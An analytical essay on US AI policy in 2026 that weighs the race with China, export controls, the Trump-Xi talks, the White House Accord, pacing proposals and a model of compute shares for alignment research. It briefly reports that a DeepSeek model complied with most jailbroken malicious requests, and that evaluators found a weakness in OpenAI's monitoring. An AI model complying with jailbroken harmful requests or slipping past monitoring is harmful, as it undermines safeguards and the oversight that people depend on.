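The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, makes extending America's lead one part of a larger plan. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues want to extend it "to buy more time to manage risks" and to gain leverage in international negotiations. They also recommend work on diplomacy and on technology that could verify an agreement between countries that distrust each other. If AI that automates AI research becomes too dangerous, they would have companies move resources out of the riskiest research. They aren't sure the benefits of slowing down would outweigh the drawbacks, but they at least describe how a country could use its lead.

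Anthropic thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China by tightening chip controls, stopping Chinese companies from copying American models and spreading American AI faster. It estimates that American models were "at least several months ahead" in May. It says a bigger lead would keep authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI, ease the pressure on companies to rush, and give Washington more influence over safety in China.

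Some evidence suggests that chips are the constraint. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei produces 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and 2% in 2027. Yet Chinese models have trailed by only months, so a huge advantage in chips has produced a fairly small one in models. Anthropic attributes the small gap to smuggling, rented chips and copying, and expects it to widen if the government stops them. Anthropic would benefit commercially if it is right, because Chinese companies sell competing models.

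Anthropic also claims that Chinese developers take less care. By its count, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese laboratories had published any safety test results as of 2025. In CAISI's tests, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests that used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. These numbers support concern about misuse but provide little evidence about whether Chinese models pursue goals their developers didn't intend.

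Rendall and colleagues object to an earlier version of the argument, in which Aschenbrenner wrote that America could "cash in" part of its lead to get alignment right. He assumed that China would not start a war to prevent an American monopoly, and that Washington would want a safety regime once it had that monopoly. Rendall and colleagues doubt both assumptions. They point out that the Trump administration promises global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about whether superintelligence would be aligned.

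Chinese reactions suggest that chip controls may also prevent cooperation on safety. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), an article in the state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, complains that Anthropic asked Washington to slow China down instead of calling for dialogue. This is only weak evidence, because a state newspaper would probably object to the controls whatever their effect on safety talks. Western critics have made related complaints. Paul Triolo's Cairo Review essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that the American approach undermines progress towards a global safety framework, and ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses the company of asserting beliefs without facing contrary evidence.

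The biggest weakness in the case for a lead over China is that American companies also compete with one another. OpenAI could be a year ahead of every Chinese developer but only a few weeks ahead of Anthropic. The known safety pauses of 2026 lasted weeks, although America's lead over China was probably several months, which left room for longer pauses. Companies may have cut the pauses short for reasons other than domestic competition, but the rival that launched a better model during OpenAI's September pause was American. A longer lead over China would produce more alignment work only if American companies could also stop racing one another.

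### What Washington did about Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model good enough to suggest that China was catching up. If rivalry crowds out safety, we would expect officials to have loosened safety rules in response. If they saw America's lead as a way to make AI safer, we would expect them to have tried to protect the lead for that reason.

Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls* reports that the US administration was considering sanctions on Chinese companies that train their models on the outputs of American ones. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, called such training "stealing". They seemed concerned mainly about unfair competition, which is a reason to protect companies' profits but has little to do with gaining time to work on alignment.

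Shakeel Hashim, the newsletter's editor, made the security case himself. He thought chip controls would work better than sanctions, because nobody knew how much of Kimi's ability came from copying. According to Kratsios, Moonshot had almost certainly used advanced Nvidia chips, either smuggled into China or accessed remotely in Thailand. In leaked remarks, DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, said he needed 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips to train a frontier model but could get only 16,000. He expected the shortage to last at least three years. Hashim also co-wrote the paper on race lobbying, which shows that someone can think the industry has exploited the race and still want to slow China down.

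A strong Chinese model, Kimi K3, did not stop members of Congress from proposing stricter safety rules in the same week. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the Frontier Act, which would require the largest developers to submit to independent audits and let the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill is far from becoming law, and news of the Hugging Face break-in arrived at the same time, so it is impossible to say how Congress would have reacted to Kimi K3 alone.

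The administration's chip policy has been inconsistent. It has allowed Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to China under licence, which is hard to reconcile with either a determined effort to outpace China or a plan to buy time for safety. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that on 16 November the Commerce Department tightened access to more advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. According to Bessent, China had ordered few H200s.

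### The talks between Trump and Xi

The two governments also began to talk about AI risks in the autumn. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes "candid, in-depth and constructive" exchanges during trade consultations on 21 September or shortly before. A few days later, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026), Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue, which was due to meet by November.

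Trump soon made clear that this had limits. On 2 October, about a week after the summit, The Star published *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But preparations continued. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quotes a speech in which Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" and to warn each other promptly about serious incidents.

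Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep a human involved in any major military operation that used AI. China's official news agency reported only Xi's broader request that the two countries work together to keep AI "under human control", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that the agreement Bessent described did not appear in any written statement released after the talks. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that by 28 November neither side had explained how it would work.

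The talks are evidence against the strongest version of the crowding-out claim, that rivalry leaves no room to cooperate on safety. They are also weak evidence against Triolo's view of export controls. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and the meeting still produced at least a verbal understanding. This evidence is weak because other subjects, such as trade, may have given China enough reason to attend.

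Anthropic's claim that a large lead makes talks more productive doesn't fit the order of events very well. The September agreement came two months after Kimi K3 suggested that the lead was shrinking. It also came two months after American agents broke into Hugging Face, which gave both governments a reason to talk regardless of who was ahead. Bessent said that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that American laboratories still had to keep their lead.

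Very little of this is alignment work. An incident channel, an exchange of testing methods and a human in the chain of command would all count as other safety work under the sorting rule. Neither government has announced joint alignment research or funding for it. Useful evidence would be a published list of tests that both countries run, or a case where one of them reported its own accident through the channel.

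### Decisions that cited the rivalry

The most direct evidence is safety measures that leaders said they dropped or adopted because of the rivalry. The clearest case is the order on testing AI models that Trump had planned to sign on 21 May 2026. He called off the ceremony hours beforehand. He said "We're leading China, we're leading everybody" and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley, 2026, *Trump says he's postponing signing an executive order on AI*).

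The draft was mild. Companies would have volunteered their models for government tests 14 to 90 days before release, according to a New York Times report cited in Broadband Breakfast's *Trump Cancels Cybersecurity-Focused AI Executive Order Hours Before Signing* (2026). Trump signed a version 12 days later that asks for access up to 30 days before release, cutting the longest possible test period by two-thirds. He never said which parts of the draft he disliked.

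Competition with China may not have been the only reason for the delay. Reuters' *Trump postpones AI executive order, cites need to compete with China* cites a Semafor report that Elon Musk, Zuckerberg and the former White House adviser David Sacks had pressed for it. Technology companies also feared that the order would slow new models and reduce their profits. If Trump wanted to please them, he could have used China as the public explanation. Even so, the administration went from opposing such oversight to requesting it (Cameron, 2026, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*).

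| Decision | How the rivalry came in | Result for safety |
|---|---|---|
| Trump revokes Biden's AI order, January 2025 | The administration used the race to justify reversing Biden's policy | Developers of the most capable models no longer had to share safety test results |
| AI Forge, from the July 2025 AI Action Plan | The plan's aim is American dominance | A new research agenda that includes alignment |
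| Planned increase for CAISI, fiscal 2027 | Officials cite dominance over foreign competitors | $17 million more for a testing centre, if Congress agrees |
| Trump postpones the testing order, May 2026 | He says it could endanger the lead | A 12-day delay and a shorter test period |
| Federal Trade Commission investigates Anthropic and OpenAI, 2026 | The agency says it doesn't want to hinder American dominance | The investigation goes ahead |

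The two measures that officials weakened or dropped concerned testing and disclosure, which count as other safety work. There is no well-documented case of the US government cancelling an alignment grant because of China. Safety staff have lost jobs for unrelated reasons. In early 2025, according to Rendall and colleagues, the administration's cost-cutting office targeted all federal employees still in their probation period, who included most of the government's AI workers. The policy covered every kind of work, so it can't be evidence about the race with China.

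AI Forge shows that the rivalry can also bring support for alignment, as Sacks's remark suggests, although the resulting research may favour military needs. On this evidence, the rivalry has harmed rules more than research budgets, partly because the budgets were so small.

### What voters say about China

The available polling suggests that voters wouldn't punish every politician who let China gain ground, and so that leaders have more choice than they sometimes claim when they cite China. The pollster David Shor, quoted by thezvi, found that "large bipartisan majorities" supported immediate government action on AI even after his poll had mentioned the risk from China. He also found that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Another national poll found that nearly eight in ten Americans wanted to slow or stop AI development.

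Shor gave no percentages for the question about China, and the answers depend heavily on its wording. "Immediate government action" could mean protecting jobs, an even more common worry among the voters he polled, 80% of whom expected AI to cause widespread job losses. A poll that reminds people of a risk also puts less pressure on their views than an election in which an opponent spends millions of dollars on advertisements about it. AI still ranked low among voters' concerns, so few people were likely to choose a candidate because of it.

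The polls therefore can't show that voters want to pay for alignment research, but they make it harder for a president or legislator to claim that public fear of China rules out safety laws. If Semafor's account is correct, the opposition that halted the May order came from a few wealthy men in the technology industry.

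## Which rules would move resources to alignment

Politicians who want to act on voters' worries about AI can choose from several proposals, but a safety rule doesn't automatically move money, chips or people to alignment. Four questions help predict whether a rule will.

- **Does it bind rivals?** In Gan's race model, a rule that limits every lab's capability research to 10% of its compute cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 52%. If only one of the three labs accepts the limit, the chance falls to just 68%.
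- **Does it change the payoff from speed?** If being early still pays as well as before, companies will look for ways to stay early.
- **Can outsiders check it?** If they can't, a careful company has no way of knowing whether its rivals comply.
- **Can a company meet it by relabelling work?** Suppose a company counts 6% of its compute as safety and a law requires 10%. If it can reclassify 4% of borderline work as safety, it complies without changing what anyone does.

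Here are rough answers for five measures. Embedded evaluators stand for pacing, because they are the part of it that companies have promised.

| Measure | Binds rivals | Changes the payoff from speed | Outsiders can check | Open to relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Six signatories, voluntarily | Hardly | Only auditors the companies choose | Yes, because it sets no amount |
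| Embedded evaluators | Companies that volunteer | Only alongside a limit on speed | Yes, if evaluators can report freely | Less, because evaluators see the work |
| Minimum compute shares | Yes, if they are law | Yes, if they also limit capability research | Partly | Yes, for the safety share |
| Frontier Act | The largest developers, if it passes | Somewhat, through the threat of suspension | Yes, through auditors | Yes, because an audit sets no amount |
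| Public money for alignment | No need | Indirectly, by making safety cheaper | Yes, grant by grant | By applicants for grants |

A measure can also do well on all four questions but mostly fund testing and monitoring, which count as other safety work under the sorting rule.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*, the companies were the chipmaker Nvidia and the AI developers Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and xAI.

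The text is one page long and asks each company for four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they don't hack other systems. An internal team checks that the monitoring works. An independent auditor or evaluator also checks the monitoring, and an independent committee of the board oversees the results. The signatories also agree to meet regularly to set standards, and they accept that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

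Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts notes in *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, it doesn't create a common government-appointed auditor or specify one testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, and the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the auditor's findings.

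Gan argues that these audits won't slow the race, because each lab still gains as much as before from speeding up. Turning the four layers into law would still let every lab choose its own speed. The audits could lower the danger by making labs put more effort into safety, but that benefit also appears limited. In the model, even with safety at 25% of every lab's compute, racing labs face a 54% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% under a common limit on capability research.

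Gan's model represents an audit as extra safety effort, but a real auditor could also find a fault that delays a release. Under the accord, companies must fix the problems that auditors find, so a strict board committee could slow its own company down. Rival companies' committees don't have to be equally strict, and if they aren't, only the strict company would be delayed.

The accord may also affect lawsuits. Arnold & Porter, another law firm, writes in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that voluntary commitments can over time shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. If courts began to treat the four layers as ordinary care, a company that skipped them to launch sooner might have to pay for the harm its model did. That would make launching early less attractive, though it would take years and a court willing to adopt that standard.

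None of the four layers requires alignment research. A company could monitor its models' alignment, accurately report that it was poor, and spend nothing on improving alignment methods. Gan points out that the accord doesn't specify how much compute should go to safety research or who should give it up.

The administration's next step was a Super Intelligence Force, which Trump announced on 4 October. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* quotes him as saying it will "ensure that America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", an aim that belongs under strategic control. Its leaders include Emil Michael, who led the Pentagon's talks with Anthropic. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), the force will report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, or by about the start of February 2027.

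### Pacing

Pacing directly addresses the speed of AI development. AI company employees wrote a letter about pacing in July 2026, and in September Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The essay proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the industry coordinate on the pace of progress, and that countries cooperate. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

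Evaluators make it harder to cheat on an agreement about the speed of AI development, though their presence alone doesn't slow anyone down. METR and Redwood Research found a weakness in OpenAI's monitoring during a pilot review, but by late October they still hadn't verified the fix. Evaluators therefore need the right to return and check fixes, and preferably to publish what they find.

Only the coordination step would change how much companies gain from speed, and they have not yet agreed on a limit. Gan thinks a voluntary pledge on speed wouldn't hold, because each lab would gain by breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh are more hopeful when the danger is high and firms quickly notice a rival speeding up. The labs in Gan's model can't react to one another, so the model can't show whether fear of retaliation would make them keep a pledge. With good monitoring, a voluntary agreement seems more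 plausible than Gan suggests, but I wouldn't rely on one that had no penalty for breaking it.

Companies that agree to slow down may also break competition law. Gan cites Crowell & Moring's view that even the accord's regular meetings on safety standards may raise antitrust concerns. The Justice Department already weighs the benefits and harms of some joint research and standard-setting instead of banning them outright. An agreement on research speed is easier to defend than one on prices or output, but Gan doesn't claim that an exemption would be harmless. If a government set the pace itself, rivals wouldn't have to negotiate it in private.

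Slowing capability research gives alignment more time but doesn't by itself give it more resources. Under Gan's common rule with a 12-month cap on delay, capability research falls to 7.7% of compute, safety stays at 5%, and the freed compute goes to customers. The ratio of safety to capability compute improves from 1:10 to about 1:1.5, even though safety's share of the total hasn't grown. Amodei wants companies to use the extra time for safety research, and an observer can check whether they do by looking at safety's share of total compute as well as the ratio.

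The other way to slow the race in Gan's model is for every lab to publish its capability findings immediately. No lab could then get ahead of the others, and each lab would bear the full danger that its research added to. The labs would slow to the pace of the common rule without anyone ordering them to. Real companies would withhold some findings or publish them late, and foreign rivals could read what they published, so the result is more useful for showing why labs race than as a policy.

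### Minimum shares of compute

The AI Futures Project's *How to Pace the US Frontier*, published in August 2026, proposes requiring companies to give minimum shares of their compute to customers and to safety research that outsiders can see, according to Gan's summary. The plan would also restrict which models companies use for research and set a monthly ceiling on risk.

The two minimums work better together. If customers must get 45% of a company's compute and safety must get 15%, capability research can't take more than 40%. With only the safety minimum, a racing company could meet it by taking compute from customers while maintaining or even increasing capability research, as the labs in Gan's race model do. The model exaggerates this shift because its labs get no reward for serving customers during the race, but real companies also have a reason to protect research that might win them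 the market.

A limit on compute for capability research has to be tight to slow takeoff much. In Gan's model, cutting capability research from 50% of a lab's compute to 25% lengthens takeoff from 18 months to only about 22. Halving the compute slows research by less than half, and the lab's stock of chips keeps growing in the meantime.

### Should customers or capability research pay?

In the main case of *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan considers one regulated lab that starts with 50% of its compute in capability research, 5% in safety and 45% serving customers, so raising safety's share means cutting one of the others. The regulator wants the lowest chance of catastrophe, but won't let customers lose more than about two months' worth of service or let any advance in capability arrive more than a year late.

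Taking chips for alignment from customers reduces their service for a while but doesn't delay new capabilities. Taking them from capability research slows progress, which gives safety researchers longer to learn before each dangerous capability arrives but also keeps the lab at each level of danger for longer. In Gan's main case, the extra learning outweighs the longer exposure, and a chip taken from capability research cuts the hazard by 25% more than a chip taken from customers.

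Slowing research hurts customers too, because better models reach them later. They may also wait longer for extra compute, because the lab frees half of its compute when the takeoff period ends and it no longer needs capability research. Each month of delay would deprive customers of a lot of service if they could use those chips at once, but much less if they couldn't because the chips suited training better than serving customers.

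| Where a percentage point of safety compute comes from | Service lost | Hazard cut per unit of service lost |
|---|---|---|
| Customers | 0.39 | 0.084 |
| Capability research, if customers could use all the freed compute | 0.66 | 0.062 |
| Capability research, if they could use none of it | 0.37 | 0.111 |

Taking resources from customers therefore sacrifices less in the first case, and taking them from capability research sacrifices less in the second. The units of service are an index, so they are only useful for comparing rows.

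The dividing line follows from Gan's assumption that the value of service grows with the square root of the compute behind it. Let u be the share of compute that customers keep during the takeoff period and c the share they could use afterwards. Finishing then raises the value of their service by

√(c ÷ u) − 1.

Capability research is the better source of compute for alignment when this gain is below 34%. Customers keep 35.2% under the best constant rule that takes compute from them, so the gain reaches 34% when c is 63.5%. If customers could use all the freed compute, c would be 95% and the gain 64%, so the compute for alignment should come from them. If they could use none of it, c would stay at 45% and the gain would be 13%, so compute should come from research as well.

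The 63.5% figure is sensitive to the assumptions. If extra compute loses its value to customers faster than the square root implies, capability research becomes the better source however much of the freed compute they could use. If it loses value more slowly, customers can be the better source even when they could use none of it. A regulator willing to take much more service from customers should also turn to capability research, because each further cut hurts customers more.

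Gan also finds that once capability research takes more than about 64% of a lab's compute, extra compute for safety should always come from research, because trimming such a large share causes little delay. According to Anthropic's accounts, at least 73% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers, so Gan concludes that its extra safety compute should come from research. But not all of that 73% is research, so the research share could be below 64%. Gan's other argument is that Anthropic already has more demand than it can serve, which suggests that it values research compute more than the sales it gives up.

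When a lab spends compute on safety matters more than where that compute comes from, at least when the sacrifice is small. If the lab takes a constant 14.8% of its compute from customer service and spends it on safety, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it instead starts with more than a third of its compute in safety and reduces the share in steps, the chance falls to 51% for the same loss of service. Starting high helps because early safety knowledge reduces every later danger, and customers lose less while models are still relatively weak. Letting the regulator cut capability research as well lowers the chance by less than one further percentage point.

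A minimum share that stayed the same for years would miss much of this benefit. But all these results depend on Gan's assumed hazards, and no regulator knows how far a takeoff has progressed. A simple rule would set a high safety minimum when a company first automates most of its AI engineering and lower it later.

### Law

A law can bind companies that would never sign an accord. An audit duty, such as the one in Illinois's SB 315, lets an outsider check whether a company follows its own safety procedures, but it doesn't by itself set how much the company must spend on alignment. The content of the standard matters more than having an auditor, because a company with modest procedures can pass an honest audit of them.

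The European Union's AI Act applies to foreign developers that offer general-purpose models in Europe, including Chinese ones. The European Commission can evaluate a model, demand changes and restrict its sale. It can also fine the provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. Half a month's revenue is about 4% of a year's, so a company that earned that much extra by launching a month early would gain more than it lost to a 3% fine. The power to keep a model off the market is therefore a stronger deterrent than the fine.

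The proposed federal Frontier Act would combine independent audits with a power of this kind, letting the commerce secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. If rushing a model earns a company one extra month of sales and a suspension would cost it six, rushing is profitable unless it raises the chance of suspension by more than one in six. Because the power is limited to imminent catastrophic risks, the secretary would presumably use it rarely, so it would do little to discourage rushing.

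These laws would mostly direct money to evaluation and documentation. They would move resources to alignment if regulators refused to accept a model until the developer had fixed the cause of its misbehaviour, because alignment research would then be the quickest way to market. A test that a company can pass by adding a filter would not have that effect.

### Public money

Governments can pay for alignment research without binding any company or reaching agreement with a rival government. Applicants for grants such as those from Britain's Alignment Project describe their work in advance, so outsiders can judge whether it is alignment research. Some researchers may relabel existing projects as alignment to get the money, but a panel can assess an application more easily than an auditor can classify thousands of jobs on a company's chips.

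The amounts are small compared with what companies control. On the earlier estimate, each percentage point of Anthropic's research compute was worth about $65 million in the first half of 2026. A rule that moved one point to alignment would therefore shift more resources than the £27 million Britain's Alignment Project has raised so far, if the company actually changed what it worked on. Public money is better suited to research that no company wants to do, or whose results a company might prefer not to publish.

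A government could also raise the money by taxing compute. Gan mentions that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. A 1% tax on what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in those six months would have raised about $90 million. A chip tax would apply to every company that bought or rented chips in the country, whatever the chips were for, so nobody could avoid it by labelling capability research as safety research. But it would also tax safety experiments, and Jensen and colleagues' model implies that more expensive compute can lower safety when the safety tax is low. A grant programme that supplied compute for alignment would offset some of that harm.

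### Objections

Many people object that rules hurt the companies and countries careful enough to obey them. Within one country, a rule that binds everyone barely changes the competitors' ranking if nobody cheats, but Chinese companies are harder to bind. Gan's results partly answer this objection, because moving compute from customers to safety doesn't delay capabilities. Even the constant rules that cut research to make room for much more safety work delay progress by at most five and a half months, and the AI Futures Project thinks a rival would need about a year to catch up.

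This reply has two weaknesses. Companies buy chips partly with what customers pay them, but Gan assumes that their stock of chips grows at the same rate whoever gives up the compute. The measures that cause no delay also leave a 51% chance of catastrophe in Gan's main case. Reducing that to 6% requires the common rule, which adds a delay of 51 months. No country would accept that delay unless its rivals slowed down too.

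A more technical objection is that nobody can reliably tell safety research from capability research. Gan tests how much this matters by having a regulator fix the shares before it knows how safety research works, under 13 different assumptions. In the ten where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the regulator's ignorance raises the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points in the main case. In the other three, it can raise the chance by up to 5.9 points when customers could use all the freed compute. In those cases, the regulator sets the safety share too low because safety research slows progress less than it expected.

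Auditors should therefore focus more on whether safety projects also speed up capability than on which projects will succeed. A minimum share for customers avoids some of the difficulty. Gan cites research showing that cloud providers can tell whether a job is training a model or running one, which is easier than judging a researcher's purpose. Companies also run models for their own research, so an auditor would still have to check that the jobs served real customers.

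The remaining objection is that large companies will shape the rules to keep out small ones. Baker Botts reports that Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission and a vice chair of the new force, has warned against companies using safety concerns to lobby for a "moat". He would rather enforce existing law. His concern is reasonable because fixed costs are a greater burden on small companies. If audits and the staff to handle them cost $20 million a year, that is about 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, but 20% of annual revenue for a company with $100 million in yearly sales.

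Legislators can reduce the problem by exempting small developers, as the Frontier Act does by covering only the largest. A required share of compute also scales with the company's size. Existing law has a different weakness. It mostly applies after someone has been harmed, and fines and damages are of little use after a catastrophe.

Gan's race model complicates the objection, because fewer competitors usually means a slower race. A rule that protected incumbents could therefore lower the danger simply by slowing the race. But it would also concentrate AI in fewer hands, which Narayanan and Kapoor consider a risk in itself, and leave the public dependent on companies that had helped to write their own rules. The accord already makes its six signatories jointly responsible for setting standards. If those standards place no burden on the six and shut out everyone else, Ferguson's suspicion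 will look justified.
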